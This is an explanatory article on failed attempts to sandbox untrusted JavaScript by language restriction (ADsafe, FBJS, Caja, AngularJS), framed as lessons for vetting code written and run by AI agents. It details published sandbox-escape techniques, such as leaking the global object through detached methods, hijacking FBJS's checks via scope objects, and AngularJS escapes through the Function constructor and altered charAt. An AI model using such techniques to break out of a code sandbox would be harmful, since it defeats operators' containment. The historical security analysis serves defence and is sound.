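# What failed attempts to sandbox untrusted JavaScript by restricting the language imply for vetting AI-written code

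## What does it mean to make code safe by restricting its language?

A sandbox is any mechanism that limits what a program can reach or change. A language-based sandbox does this by restricting what the program's text may contain. Its designers choose part of a programming language, called a *language subset*, and define it with rules. The sandbox runs only programs that follow those rules. Most other sandboxes isolate a program in its own process or machine, but a language-based sandbox runs it alongside trusted code, so safety depends almost entirely on the rules. The question is whether such rules can make it safe to run a program without trusting its author.

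From about 2007, several of the largest web companies tried to make untrusted code safe by restricting JavaScript, the language that browsers run, but researchers kept finding ways around the restrictions. *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) calls the approach "a brittle technology" and notes that the makers of one such system, Google's Caja, had disclosed at least a dozen bugs that broke its sandbox.

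The question matters again because of AI agents, systems in which a language model writes code and runs it immediately to complete a task, often without a person reading it first. The machine that runs the code may hold a company's records, a user's mail, or the passwords and keys to other services. An obvious safeguard is a filter that reads the code and rejects anything dangerous, which is what the web companies tried. An AI model differs from an advertiser in skill and motive, but whoever runs the machine has the same problem the web publishers had, because they can read the code but have no good way to vouch for its author.

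### Strangers' code on a publisher's page

Much of the demand for restricted versions of JavaScript came from advertising. A publisher rented part of a page to an advertising network. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth explain in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* that the network often sublet the space to another network, which might sublet it again before an advertiser bought it. The trusted page (the *host*) included a small piece of JavaScript that fetched the advertisement (the *guest*), which was itself a program. Edge (2009) pointed out in *All the malware that's fit to print* that the script on the host page had the same rights as any other script there. Politz and colleagues list what a hostile script could do with those rights: steal the cookies that keep a reader logged in, read password fields, or quietly plant false stock news in a financial newspaper.

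In September 2009, readers of the New York Times website saw a window that imitated an antivirus scanner, reported infections and offered a free cure that was itself malware. Princeton CITP's *NY Times Should Report on NY Times Ad Malware* gives a first-hand account. According to the newspaper's own post, *Times Site Was Victim of a Malicious Ad Swap*, the culprit had posed as a national advertiser, run ordinary product advertisements for a week, and then swapped them over the weekend for the false warning. The supposed advertiser was Vonage, an internet telephone company. Because Vonage had bought space before, the paper let an outside vendor it had never vetted deliver the advertisements, according to the Times report excerpted in Daring Fireball's *NYTimes.com Delivered Malware Through Rogue Ad Server* (2009).

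Early guesses blamed the resale chain. This was plausible enough, since by the account in SC Media's *New York Times inadvertently sold ad space to hackers* a third-party vendor handled about half of the site's advertisements and nobody at the paper reviewed them. In fact the Times had sold the space directly. (Politz and colleagues still list the case among attacks that came through trustworthy networks.)

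There was nothing wrong with the advertisement for the week before the swap, so an inspection on the day of purchase would have found nothing. Edge adds that the top-level code looked unremarkable to anyone who did not already know that the server behind it was a fake. Checking a program's text protects a page only if the checked text is what runs. In the arrangement that Politz and colleagues describe, the approved copy therefore sits on a server that the publisher trusts, and the rules also have to stop the guest from loading more code later. Even then, rules about syntax can't stop an advertisement from lying. A confined guest could still have shown a fake virus warning inside its own rectangle, and the rules could have prevented only the takeover of the whole window.

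Browsers already had a tool for keeping content apart, the iframe, which is in effect a page nested inside the page. Publishers had a commercial reason to avoid it. Maffeis and Taly explain in *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript* that an iframe confines an advertisement to one part of the page, which rules out the better-paid kind that floats over the rest. Facebook had a similar difficulty with applications written by its users, which sat inside people's profiles and had to interact with them. The iframe was also too permissive, because a script inside one could still open windows and contact servers, and its controls were coarse. Finifter and colleagues give the example of Flash, a browser plug-in of the time. The available frame restrictions could allow all plug-ins or none, whereas a language-based sandbox could allow Flash only in a fully patched version.

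The remaining option was to strip out every script, as most webmail, blogs and wikis did. Miller, Samuel and colleagues complained in *Caja* (2008) that such sanitizers "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". There was clearly demand for something better. In December 2008, Yahoo launched a development platform for My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail that used Caja for protection, which immediately gave Caja 275 million users (Willison, 2008).

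### A little JavaScript

Most of the trouble that followed came from ordinary features of the language. JavaScript keeps data in *objects*, and an object is a collection of named *properties*:

```js
const lamp = { colour: "red", watts: 40 };
lamp.colour;              // "red"
```

Here the programmer has written the property's name into the program, after a dot. There is a second form, with square brackets, which MDN's *Property accessors*, a page in Mozilla's reference work for web developers, sets beside the first. In this form the program works out the name as it runs:

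```js
const key = "col" + "our";
lamp[key];                // "red"
```

`lamp.colour` and `lamp[key]` reach the same property when `key` holds the string `"colour"`, but a tool that searches the text for the word `colour` finds only the first.

A program can also use properties that an object does not itself have:

```js
lamp.toString();          // "[object Object]"
```

`lamp` has no `toString` property of its own. The engine looks for a property first on the object, then on the object's *prototype*, a second object from which the first inherits, then on the prototype's own prototype, and so on. If no object in this chain has the property, the result is `undefined`. MDN's *Object prototypes* traces this search through several cases. Finifter and colleagues point out that all the chains on a given page end in one shared object, `Object.prototype`, so a property that any script adds there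 appears on every object in the page.

The word `this` causes more confusion than anything else in the language, and it causes it in a few lines:

```js
const heater = {
  watts: 900,
  power: function () { return this.watts; }
};
heater.power();           // 900
const power = heater.power;
power();                  // undefined
```

The function is the same both times. MDN's *this* suggests thinking of `this` as a hidden parameter, whose value depends on how a program calls the function and not on where the programmer defined it. In the first call `this` is the heater. In the second the function stands alone, and `this` becomes the *global object*, which has no `watts`. (In strict mode, a variant of the language that a program can opt into, `this` would be `undefined` and the second call would fail with an error.)

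The global object is the one from which a program can reach nearly everything else. Ordinary top-level variables are properties of it:

```js
var greeting = "hello";
window.greeting;          // "hello"
```

The global object is called `window` in a browser and `global` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, according to MDN's *Global object*. A sandbox needs to keep this object from untrusted code more than any other, but in the heater example an ordinary function call was enough to obtain it.

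Finally, the browser represents the page itself as a tree of objects, the Document Object Model or DOM. Scripts change the page by changing the tree:

```js
document.querySelector("h1").textContent = "Today's weather";
```

This line finds the first main heading and changes its text. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* describes the full tree. For a sandbox, the important point is that code can also move up the tree. Every element has a property that leads to its document, and the document has one that leads to `window`. Politz and colleagues stress that a guest that gets a direct reference to any element, even a paragraph of plain text, can therefore reach the network, stored data and the user's location.

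### Checker, rewriting and wrappers

Language-based sandboxes address these hazards with three tools, combined in different proportions. The *static checker* reads the guest's source code before it runs and accepts or rejects it. A parser first turns the code into a *syntax tree*, a structured form that lets the checker distinguish a property name from a word in a comment. Finifter and colleagues describe checkers of this period as looking for uses of global variables (and of `this`, which can refer to the global object), property names that the designers knew to be dangerous, and constructs such as `eval`, which runs a string as code. Constructs like `eval` had to be banned because a static checker cannot inspect code that is created only when the program runs. Static checking was especially appealing for advertising because every network in the resale chain could run the same check on the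 same code, without relying on the network before it.

The checker cannot in general determine what `key` will hold in `lamp[key]` when the program runs. It could reject every such expression, but much harmless JavaScript looks up properties this way. Sandboxes therefore use a second tool, *rewriting*, which changes the guest's source so that risky operations pass through a check at run time. The sandbox replaces `lamp[key]` with something like `get(lamp, key)`, where `get` is a trusted function that examines the actual name and blocks forbidden ones. Maffeis and Taly observe that the guest gains nothing by disguising the name, because the check runs on the finished string.

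A guest that could access nothing outside itself would be safe but useless, so it also needs *wrappers*, trusted functions or objects that stand between it and more powerful ones. For example, a weather application that has to reword a heading might get an object with a `setText` function, which changes the real heading without giving the application access to it. In reviewing ADsafe, the sandbox that Yahoo proposed for advertisements, Politz and colleagues found that the wrappers had to control both what they returned and what they accepted, since a guest might pass in a counterfeit object that collects references. The wrappers also had to control what the browser delivered, because when a reader clicks on an element, the browser calls the guest's function directly and passes it a description of the click that includes that element.

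None of the tools is much use alone. The checker can safely accept `get(lamp, key)` only if `get` works correctly, and `get` can work correctly only if the checker has stopped the guest from replacing it. Politz and colleagues conclude that omitting a single check can break the whole sandbox.

### Permission by reference

Wrappers do not determine which objects a guest should have in the first place. Under the *object-capability* principle, code has permission to use an object only if it holds a reference to it. Miller, Samuel and colleagues start from JavaScript's memory safety, which means that one object can call on another only if it has a reference to it; a program cannot invent an address and look there. An object-capability language adds that an object can affect the world outside itself only through the references it holds, and that it begins with no powerful ones. A host can therefore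 keep a guest off the network by never passing it anything that leads to the network.

Desktop operating systems, by contrast, mostly attach permission to identity. A program runs as its user and may do whatever the user may do. Miller, Samuel and colleagues point to Solitaire, which could delete all of a player's files without exploiting any bug. In their scheme, a module that displays the local weather cannot communicate with a module that has access to a bank account unless the page deliberately gives both a reference to the same object.

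Miller's *From E to EcmaScript and back again* lists four ways one object, Bob, can get a reference to another, Carol. An object that already has references to both can pass Bob the reference to Carol. Bob can create Carol. Bob's creator can supply the reference at creation, or the two can be connected when the system starts. Because the list is short, a reviewer can work out the most that guest code could do by tracing references, without judging its author's intentions.

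Unrestricted JavaScript lets a program obtain references that nobody chose to give it. It can do so through a global object that all code can reach, shared prototypes that any code can change, or a `this` that turns into `window`. The language subset is meant to close those routes. Miller, Samuel and colleagues presented Caja as the discovery that removing enough of JavaScript leaves an object-capability language.

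### Anderson's three demands

To judge whether all the routes were closed, researchers applied a standard much older than the web. It comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The difficult case was a malicious user who was authorized to use the system and run programs on it. An advertisement on a web page is in much the same position. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and be sure they have done so completely.

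Politz and colleagues treat a web sandbox as a reference monitor. They take their wording from the study's later passage on proof, which requires that the mechanism "cannot be circumvented". They infer that a sandbox needs a precise statement of what it guarantees and a proof that covers every guest program that could pass the checker.

JavaScript makes each demand hard to meet. The monitor is itself JavaScript and shares its memory with the guest, so a guest that can alter a shared prototype or replace a checking function can tamper with the monitor. For the monitor to be invoked every time, inheritance, computed names, detached functions and browser events must all go through a check. The web sandboxes look better on size, at least compared with the operating system that Anderson criticized as too large, which had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions. ADsafe's run-time library had 1,800 lines,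 but they included about 60 calls to DOM methods, 50 run-time assertions and 40 type tests, and Politz and colleagues still found them hard to review. The library's guarantees also depend on the browser's JavaScript engine, which is far larger.

Anderson's study was pessimistic about adding security to a system that was not designed for it, and a safe subset of an existing language is that kind of addition. The study was also pessimistic about hiring experts to break into a system and then repairing the flaws they find. Every such team that the panel knew of had succeeded in breaking in, and the study argued that even a failure would leave the system's security unknown.

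## How did ADsafe, FBJS and Caja try to contain a program?

In 2008 a standards workshop met to consider whether JavaScript needed a secure replacement. In *Secure ECMAScript* (ECMAScript is the standard's name for JavaScript), Douglas Crockford (2008) proposed a safe subset of the language as the immediate remedy. He saw two ways to enforce the subset. A host could rewrite untrusted code and restrain it at run time, or it could validate the code's text and run it unchanged. Crockford, who worked at Yahoo, chose validation for his system, ADsafe. Facebook chose rewriting for FBJS, as did Google for Caja.

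### ADsafe

ADsafe consists of a static checker and a library. The checker is JSLint, a tool for catching sloppy JavaScript, with security rules that Crockford added. Politz and colleagues note that it still rejected programs for bad indentation and unused variables, neither of which matters for security.

The security rules address hazards in the language. JSLint rejects `eval` and `this`, which can refer to the global object. It also rejects `with`, which changes where the engine looks for variables and so defeats static analysis. It rejects code that catches exceptions because an exception object can reveal the library's internals. The only global variables a guest may use are `ADSAFE` and a few built-ins such as `Math`.

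JSLint also refuses a list of property names, and Politz and colleagues explain why each is banned. JavaScript calls `valueOf` and `toString` automatically when it converts an object to a number or a string, so a guest that supplied its own versions could run code during the library's checks. In browsers of the time, `caller`, `callee` and `arguments` could expose functions that were still running, including the library's. `prototype` and `__proto__` lead to objects that the whole page shares, and `constructor` can lead to `eval`. Names that start with an underscore are banned because the library uses them for its private data, for lack of private properties in JavaScript.

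A guest can evade a denylist of names by computing a name, so JSLint also restricts square brackets. They may contain only a literal string, a literal number or an expression that must produce a number. According to Crockford's page on ADsafe, JSLint rejects `a[i]` because `i` might hold a dangerous name, but accepts `a[+i]` because the plus sign always yields a number. For everything else, the programmer has to call a library function, `ADSAFE.get(a, i)`, which checks the name at run time. In *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, Crockford (2008) conceded that this "can be annoying".

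A program that passes all this can compute but cannot touch the page. For that it needs the library, which hands it an object called `dom`:

```js
ADSAFE.go("WEATHER_", function (dom, lib) {
  var note = dom.tag("p");
  dom.append(note);
});
```

This widget adds an empty paragraph to its own part of the page. `dom.tag` first looks up `"p"` in an allowlist of harmless element types, which leaves out `script` because a new script element could load code that JSLint has not checked. It then creates the real element and returns it inside a wrapper called a *Bunch*. The Bunch stores the element under the name `__nodes__`, which the guest cannot write in its program or pass to `ADSAFE.get`. About twenty functions manipulate Bunches for the guest, and Crockford warned in his slides that "the wrappers must be flawless".

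ADsafe also requires the publisher, for example, to give every element on the page a different identifier if it has one, and not to add methods to the built-in prototypes that would let an advertisement escape the sandbox. Crockford added the rule about prototypes only after Maffeis and Taly reported the problem, and JSLint can't enforce it because it checks the advertisement, not the publisher's page.

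### FBJS

Facebook did control the page. Its servers fetched each application from the developer, checked and rewrote the code, and placed the result inside the user's profile. The developer wrote what looked like ordinary JavaScript:

```js
document.title;
this.rows;
forecast["to" + "day"];
```

By the account of Maffeis and Taly, the browser received something close to this:

```js
a12345_document.title;
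ref(this).rows;
a12345_forecast[idx("to" + "day")];
```

Facebook's preprocessor put a prefix unique to each application, such as `a12345_`, in front of every top-level name in that application's code. The name `document` became `a12345_document`, which referred to Facebook's wrapper for the real `document`. If Facebook supplied no wrapper for a browser object, the prefixed name was undefined. The prefixes also kept two applications from colliding when both used a variable called `rows`.

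Adding a prefix to `this` would have changed the meaning of most programs, so Facebook left it in place and passed its value through a function called `ref`, which returned `null` if the value was `window` and otherwise returned the object unchanged. Computed property names passed through `idx`, which checked the finished string against a denylist and replaced a forbidden name with `__unknown__`, a property that held nothing useful. The preprocessor made the same substitution for forbidden names written directly in the source. Facebook also barred `with` and redefined a few built-in functions, such as `valueOf`, that could return the global object.

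The two checking functions were themselves JavaScript in the same page. After researchers found in 2008 that an application could replace them, Facebook moved them into an object called `$FBJS`, whose name applications could not use.

Renaming also caused a smaller problem, unrelated to attackers. Some top-level names have a built-in meaning that they lose when the prefix is added. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*, give the example of a bare call to `toString()`, which normally describes the global object but fails with an error when renamed to `a12345_toString()`. They had defined a stricter subset in which they could prove that renaming never changes what a program does. It excludes `this` and property names computed in square brackets, so programmers can't read array elements in the usual way. They thought it might suit applications written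 from scratch, but Facebook's developers already had both features and would have had to give them up.

### Caja

Caja was the most ambitious of the three because its designers wanted to enforce the object-capability principle itself, and banning certain names was only part of how they did it. A Java program checked the source against fixed rules and then rewrote it to insert calls to a run-time library, a process the designers called "cajoling". Ihab Awad describes in *Google Caja* the machinery he built for this, which searched the syntax tree for patterns and replaced them with others, much as a text editor searches for and replaces strings. Google used Caja for a time to confine users' scripts in Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and spreadsheets.

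What the guest can reach depends mainly on how Caja treats names that the guest uses but does not define. Miller and colleagues give this line as an example:

```js
var list = new Foo(6);
```

Caja turns it into approximately this:

```js
var Foo = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "Foo");
var list = new (___.asCtor(Foo))(6);
```

The guest never defined `Foo`, so the rewritten program looks for it in `IMPORTS___`, an object that the host fills before the guest starts. A guest that refers to `document` gets whatever the host stored under that name, which might be a wrapper for part of the page or nothing. FBJS's prefixes had a similar effect, but the prefixed names were still in the global object shared by the whole page. Under Caja, each module has its own set of imports, which shows the host what the module was initially given.

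Caja *freezes* functions, prototypes and the standard objects that all modules share by default, so that modules can't alter them to pass messages to each other. Its designers knowingly allowed two exceptions, the clock and the random number generator. A module can use the clock to pick up signals hidden in the timing of events, and a poorly implemented random number generator might reveal how often other code had called it. ADsafe prohibits both, but for a commercial reason. Crockford wanted anyone who approved an advertisement to be confident that it would behave the same way later. Prohibiting them addresses part of what went wrong at the New York Times, where the advertisement changed after a week.

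The hardest part was `this`, whose rules Miller and colleagues describe as having "Rube-Goldbergian complexity". They dealt with it by specifying two languages. One was Cajita ("little box"), which they recommended for new code. It leaves out `this`, prototypes, the loose equality operator and several other features that both confuse people and endanger security. Its translator was small enough to run in the browser, so a page could translate and run Cajita code as a safe replacement for `eval`.

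The larger language, which the 2008 specification simply calls Caja, restores `this` so that programmers could keep their old code and habits. This takes a good deal of extra machinery. In Caja, a program that takes the `power` function off the earlier `heater` object gets a wrapper that records the heater and throws an error if called with a different `this`. By 2010 the larger dialect was Valija, which accepted still more ordinary JavaScript and which Caja implemented by translating it into Cajita. The security argument then depended on Cajita, but the added convenience made Valija programs slower.

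In both dialects of the 2008 design, a program that ran under Caja was supposed to do the same thing outside it. Any difference was supposed to cause an error rather than a silently wrong answer. The designers listed the cases where Caja fell short of this goal. For example, two objects that share a method in ordinary JavaScript appear to have different methods under Caja, because each has its own wrapper.

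### One lookup in five systems

Other groups were building similar systems. Microsoft's Web Sandbox rewrote the guest so that a layer of trusted code intercepted its operations. *Live Labs Web Sandbox* describes this as virtualizing the untrusted code, and notes that the layer could also hide differences between browsers. Dojo Secure, part of a popular JavaScript library, was closer to ADsafe. According to Zyp's documentation, *dojox.secure*, it fetched a script from another site, validated it, and gave it a restricted stand-in for one section of the page. Finifter and colleagues group Jacaranda, another static checker, with ADsafe and Dojo Secure.

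The family resemblance is easiest to see in a single expression. Politz and colleagues show what five of the systems do with the computed lookup `obj[name]`:

| System | What runs in place of `obj[name]` |
|---|---|
| ADsafe | `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` |
| Dojo Secure | `get(obj, name)` |
| Caja | `$v.r($v.ro('obj'), $v.ro('name'))` |
| Web Sandbox | `c(d.obj, d.name)` |
| FBJS | `a12345_obj[$FBJS.idx(name)]` |

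If `name` holds `"temperature"`, ADsafe's `get` finds that the string is not on the denylist and returns the property. If `name` holds `"__proto__"`, `get` throws an error and the widget stops. FBJS checks only the name and leaves the lookup to the browser, so `"__proto__"` produces a harmless read of `__unknown__` and the application continues. In the Caja and Web Sandbox versions, the program fetches even the variables `obj` and `name` through the sandbox before the lookup begins.

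FBJS, Caja and Web Sandbox insert the check automatically, so the developer can go on writing `obj[name]`. With ADsafe, the advertiser has to type `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` by hand, and JSLint rejects the program if they forget. Crockford could therefore say that ADsafe never modifies a script, even though computed lookups in its guest programs also go through a check.

### The price of a check

Programs look up properties constantly, so a check on every lookup can be expensive. Finifter and colleagues measured the cost in Firefox 3.5 with two small benchmarks, one that reads a property over and over and one that writes it. They ran each benchmark natively and then in translated form, and averaged ten runs:

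| Translator | Slowdown on reads | Slowdown on writes |
|---|---|---|
| Cajita | 21% | 20% |
| Valija | 1,493% | 1,000% |
| Web Sandbox | 1,217% | 634% |

A slowdown of 1,493% means that reads took about sixteen times as long. The loops were written to run a billion times, but Finifter and colleagues cut this to a million for the two Caja dialects so that the tests would finish in a reasonable time. They also moved the code out of the global scope, because global variables in Valija were slower still. The benchmarks only access properties, so an ordinary widget, which spends much of its time waiting for the user or the network, would have slowed down much less.

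The two Caja dialects differ in speed because of how they perform the check. Cajita writes it out in full wherever the program accesses a property, which makes the code longer but lets the browser optimize it. Valija and Web Sandbox call a function each time. Browsers had recently started to compile JavaScript into fast machine code, and the function calls interfered with that optimization.

Programmers thus had to choose between Cajita, which was quick but didn't allow `this`, and Valija, which was slow but let them write code as they usually did. The agenda for a 2009 meeting on secure ECMAScript (Ecma International, 2009) lists Project Webfoot, an attempt to speed up Caja and Web Sandbox by adding support for them to the browser.

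It is harder to say how much familiarity was worth. Maffeis and Taly cite a survey of 8,379 real widgets in which `eval` appeared in 0.4% of those for Microsoft's Windows Live and 4.7% of Google's, and computed property access appeared in 6.5% and 16.4%. By those figures, most widgets could have run with both features banned. Maffeis and Taly give no such figure for `this`, but they expected a ban on it to break many existing libraries. A company that wants outside developers to bring their applications to its platform has a strong reason to accept their existing code. The extra features made the sandbox harder to check as well as slower. Miller and colleagues wrote that Cajita was small enough for people to understand its security properties, but made no such claim for the larger language. Politz and colleagues quote an outside review that found Caja "hard to review", with no map of the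 rules it relied on or of where the code enforced them.

Advertising was better suited to checking code than to rewriting it. An advertisement is usually short and new, so its author can more easily follow unfamiliar rules, and publishers have little patience for one that slows down the page. Advertisements are also resold between networks. Finifter and colleagues point out that a network which receives rewritten code from a partner has to confirm that the partner rewrote it correctly, which is much harder than running JSLint again. Crockford suggested that publishers could also run JSLint after delivery to test whether an advertiser had kept to the rules. Yahoo proposed ADsafe for advertisements but, as Willison recorded, adopted Caja for the applications on My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail.

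The static checkers traded some control for speed. Caja and Web Sandbox checked each access as it happened, so a host could supply an allowlist of properties known to be safe. The static checkers, ADsafe, Dojo Secure and Jacaranda, all used denylists, which their designers had written for an otherwise empty page in a fixed set of browsers. If a dangerous property was missing from the list, for example because the publisher's own scripts had added it, any guest that knew its name could access it.

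## How did programs reach objects they were forbidden to name?

A denylist can contain the right name and still fail to protect the object behind it. Rules about program text act on names, but an attacker needs only a reference, and JavaScript offers many ways to get a reference to an object without writing its name. An ordinary object, for instance, inherits a property called `constructor`, which leads to the function that made it:

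```js
const lamp = { colour: "red" };
lamp.constructor;         // the built-in function Object
```

Programmers call features of this kind *reflection*. Through them a program can inspect or obtain its own functions, objects and environment.

ADsafe and FBJS both blocked `constructor` by name. A forbidden object is harder to block when a permitted function returns it. The guest's code then contains only a permitted call, so a static checker finds nothing to reject. Preventing this requires knowing what every permitted function, including the host's own, can return however the guest calls it.

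### Two methods in Facebook's library

Maffeis and Taly found two such functions in the FBJS of late 2008 while trying to prove that an application could not reach `window`. `setSendSuccessHandler`, a method of Facebook's live-message objects, and `htmlEncode`, a method available on every string, both returned `this`.

That was harmless if the guest called the method on a message or string, because `this` was then an object the guest already had. But a guest could store the method in a variable and call it without an object. `this` then became the global object, as it did with the heater's detached `power` function, and the method returned it to the guest. Facebook's preprocessor put the `ref` check around every `this` in an application's code, but the method that leaked the global object was in Facebook's own library.

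Facebook had assumed that an application would call these methods only on the objects they belonged to. The fix made each method check that `this` was not `window`. The flaw affected every browser that ran JavaScript, because the language standard requires a method called without its object to receive the global object, `window`, as `this`.

Some of JavaScript's built-in functions can also return the global object, `window`. Maffeis and Taly list four: `valueOf`, which every object inherits, and the array methods `concat`, `sort` and `reverse`. They barred all four names from the subsets in which they could prove that a program never obtains the global object. They also considered leaving the functions available and changing them to return `null` instead of `window`, but thought this would be hard or impossible to enforce in practice. Another option was to delete the functions before the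 guest program started. Deletion was permanent in Safari, but in Firefox, deleting the built-in `Array` brought back a fresh copy with its original `sort`.

ADsafe's ban on `this` would not have prevented a leak like Facebook's, because JSLint enforced the ban on the advertisement's code, and the leak comes from what trusted functions return. If a method in ADsafe's library had returned its own `this` without checking it, an advertisement could have called it detached from its object and gained access to the page without using `this` itself.

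### Replacing the checks themselves

Maffeis and Taly also found that an application could switch off `ref` and `idx`, the two functions that checked values and property names at run time. They thought this more significant than their other discovery.

The flaw depended on how JavaScript stores variables. The engine keeps a function's local variables in a *scope object*, and when the program uses a name, the engine searches the innermost scope first and then works outward to the global object. If two scopes contain the same name, the inner one wins:

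```js
var unit = "celsius";
function report() {
  var unit = "kelvin";
  return unit;
}
report();                 // "kelvin"
```

A guest that could declare its own variable called `ref` could therefore hide Facebook's. The preprocessor prevented this by prefixing variable names, so a guest's `ref` became `a12345_ref`. It left property names alone because prefixing them would have broken ordinary objects. This was safe as long as variables and properties were separate, but a scope object's properties are variables in that scope. A guest that got hold of a scope object could give it a property called `ref`, and code running in that scope would then use the guest's function as the check.

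Programs normally can't get hold of any scope object except the global one. Maffeis and colleagues found two ways around this in the standard of the time. A program could throw a function as an exception, catch it and call it, or it could have a named function call itself. In both cases the standard made the scope object the value of `this` during the call. Facebook passed `this` through `ref`, but `ref` checked only whether it was `window`, so it let scope objects through. The designers had assumed that `window` was the only dangerous value `this` could have.

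Whether an attack worked depended on the browser:

| Browser | Through an exception | Through a function calling itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | worked | worked |
| Opera and Chrome | worked | failed |
| Firefox | failed | worked |
| Internet Explorer 7 | failed | failed |

The attacks failed where the browser departed from the standard by setting `this` to `window` instead of the scope object, because `ref` recognized `window` and returned `null`. Safari was therefore the most exposed, since it followed the standard on both points, while Internet Explorer 7 was not vulnerable to these attacks because it followed the standard on neither. Testing FBJS only in Internet Explorer would have missed the flaw, and a later version of that browser that corrected its handling of `this` would have let the attacks work without any change to Facebook's code.

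Maffeis and Taly demonstrated the flaws with a link that opened an unauthorized dialog box. An attacker with the same access could have read the page's cookie, changed the user's profile, interfered with other applications or suppressed Facebook's advertisements.

Facebook fixed all of this within 24 hours of hearing about it. It addressed the scope attacks by moving the two checks into `$FBJS`, so a guest could still obtain a scope object but could no longer use it to replace the checks. Maffeis and Taly recommended that `$FBJS.ref` also refuse to return scope objects, partly because a guest that could manipulate its own scope could still behave differently after renaming.

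The repair was quick and stopped the reported attacks. But Maffeis and colleagues mention that several teams had found flaws in FBJS over time, and that Facebook fixed each one promptly. They then report another flaw that they found themselves.

### Three years of patches in AngularJS

The same kind of failure went on for much longer in AngularJS, Google's framework for building web applications. An AngularJS page is built from *templates*, which are pieces of HTML with small *expressions* in double braces:

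```html
<td>{{ friend.name }}</td>
```

The framework evaluates each expression and puts the result on the page. Expressions use a limited subset of JavaScript, and the site's own developer normally writes them, so no untrusted code is involved. But an outsider can write one if the site's server inserts a user's text into a template before sending it to the browser. Whatever the user typed between double braces then runs in other visitors' browsers. This is a form of *cross-site scripting* (XSS), in which an attacker gets a trusted site to deliver the attacker's code.

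The first versions of AngularJS, 1.0 to 1.1.5, had no sandbox, according to PortSwigger's *DOM based AngularJS sandbox escapes*, by the security researcher Gareth Heyes. The framework looked up names on an object that the developer supplied, called a scope, so an expression that mentioned `alert` got the developer's `alert`, if there was one, and not the browser's. AngularJS's official guide, *Security*, says instead that every 1.x version before 1.6 had a sandbox. PortSwigger's account fits the project's changelog better, because the first restriction listed there that was aimed at reflection dates from August 2013.

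Mario Heiderich, of the security firm Cure53, showed that looking names up on a scope object instead of the global object did not limit an expression to what the developer had put on the scope. The scope was an ordinary object, so it also inherited a `constructor` property. That property held a function, and a function's own constructor is `Function`, which turns a string into new code that runs with access to the real global object.

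The repair was to block the `Function` constructor, and more restrictions followed. The changelog published by AngularJS records these, among others:

| Date | Version | Change to expressions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 1.2.0rc1 | No access to the `Function` constructor |
| October 2013 | 1.2.0-rc.3 | No access to `window` or the DOM |
| November 2013 | 1.2.0 | No names that begin or end with an underscore |
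| November 2013 | 1.2.1 | Underscore rule withdrawn |
| June 2014 | 1.2.19 | No `Object`, `__proto__` or methods for defining and looking up getters and setters; no calls to `bind`, `call` or `apply` |
| December 2015 | 1.5.0-rc.0 | No assignment on constructor properties |
| December 2016 | 1.6.0 | Sandbox removed |

Newer AngularJS applications exposed whole controllers, the objects that hold a page's logic, to their templates. The underscore rule was meant to let developers hide parts of a controller by naming convention. It lasted six days, and the changelog lists five issue numbers beside the rule's withdrawal.

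AngularJS added the June 2014 restrictions in response to a sandbox escape by Jann Horn, also of Cure53, that worked in versions 1.2.0 to 1.2.18. By then the sandbox checked for `constructor` as a property name. Horn used a built-in function that describes an object's properties, and the description it returned included the `Function` constructor as an ordinary value. The sandbox's design depended on programs having to read a property to get its value. The new restrictions blocked several of the functions and names involved, and checked objects as well as names. An expression that produced `window`, a DOM element, `Object` or the `Function` constructor now failed, regardless of the names it used.

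Checking the objects themselves addresses the weakness of a list of names, but it still depends on the checker working as written, and later attackers targeted that. Mathias Karlsson got past the sandbox in AngularJS 1.2.19 to 1.2.23 by putting a blocked built-in function in the place of a permitted one. Heyes altered `charAt`, the string method that returns a single character, so that it returned a longer string. AngularJS's parser used `charAt` to decide which characters could belong to a name, so the change made it misread the expression. The sandbox relied on the built-in functions being unchanged, but it shared them with the code it was checking, so it was not tamper-proof in Anderson's terms.

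AngularJS 1.5.0 blocked one attack on `charAt`, according to *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass*, a page by Google's bug bounty team. PortSwigger lists a variation that altered the same method less directly and worked up to version 1.5.8.

Heyes also found weaknesses that had less to do with reflection than with how the sandbox handled property names. Some versions compared property names with a list of forbidden strings, and a name wrapped in an array matched none of them. Later versions fixed this. Some versions also turned expressions into JavaScript source before running them, and a carefully chosen property name could break out of its quotation marks and run as code. That attack last worked in version 1.3.20.

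One of his attacks on the 1.4 series depended on a browser update. In Chrome 56, he found only two useful properties of the global object that an expression could look up indirectly, and AngularJS blocked both. A beta of Chrome 57 offered many more, including one that returned the current event. An event has a property that leads to an element on the page, and from there an expression could reach the document and `window`. AngularJS checked for elements but did not check this property. The browser's new features had given expressions another way out without any change to AngularJS's code. Later versions of AngularJS blocked the function that made the lookups possible.

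By the end there were published escapes for every version that had a sandbox, up to 1.5.11.

### A sandbox that its makers disowned

The AngularJS team announced in September 2016 that it would remove the sandbox, in a post that tutorialcoders' *Angular 1.6* (2016) reproduces. According to the post, the team had added the sandbox to discourage developers from putting too much application logic into templates, where it is hard to test. When someone noticed that control of a template allowed XSS, the team at first thought tightening the sandbox would prevent this. It later concluded that the sandbox was no defence but kept patching it, which it came to regret because the patches "sent the wrong message to developers". The official guide also says the team removed the sandbox because developers kept relying on it for security, even though anyone who controlled a template could always run arbitrary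 JavaScript.

Developers who read the release notes could reasonably have made the mistake of thinking that the team was maintaining a security barrier. The notes for version 1.2.0 describe the underscore rule as a way to "secure expressions", and those for June 2014 list "security fixes" that prevent arbitrary code execution. The June notes add that an application was vulnerable only if several conditions held at once, the first being that it mixed templates built on the server with templates evaluated in the browser.

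Google's bounty team went further, arguing that even a perfect sandbox could not have been a security boundary. An expression can read everything on the scope the developer supplied and change the application's state without touching a forbidden object. If the scope holds a customer's messages and a function for sending them, a hostile expression can send them without using `window`. The official guide links to a published attack of this kind that needs no sandbox escape. Google therefore told researchers not to bother escaping the sandbox. It would treat a report as XSS if they could get one of its sites to evaluate a simple subtraction in double braces.

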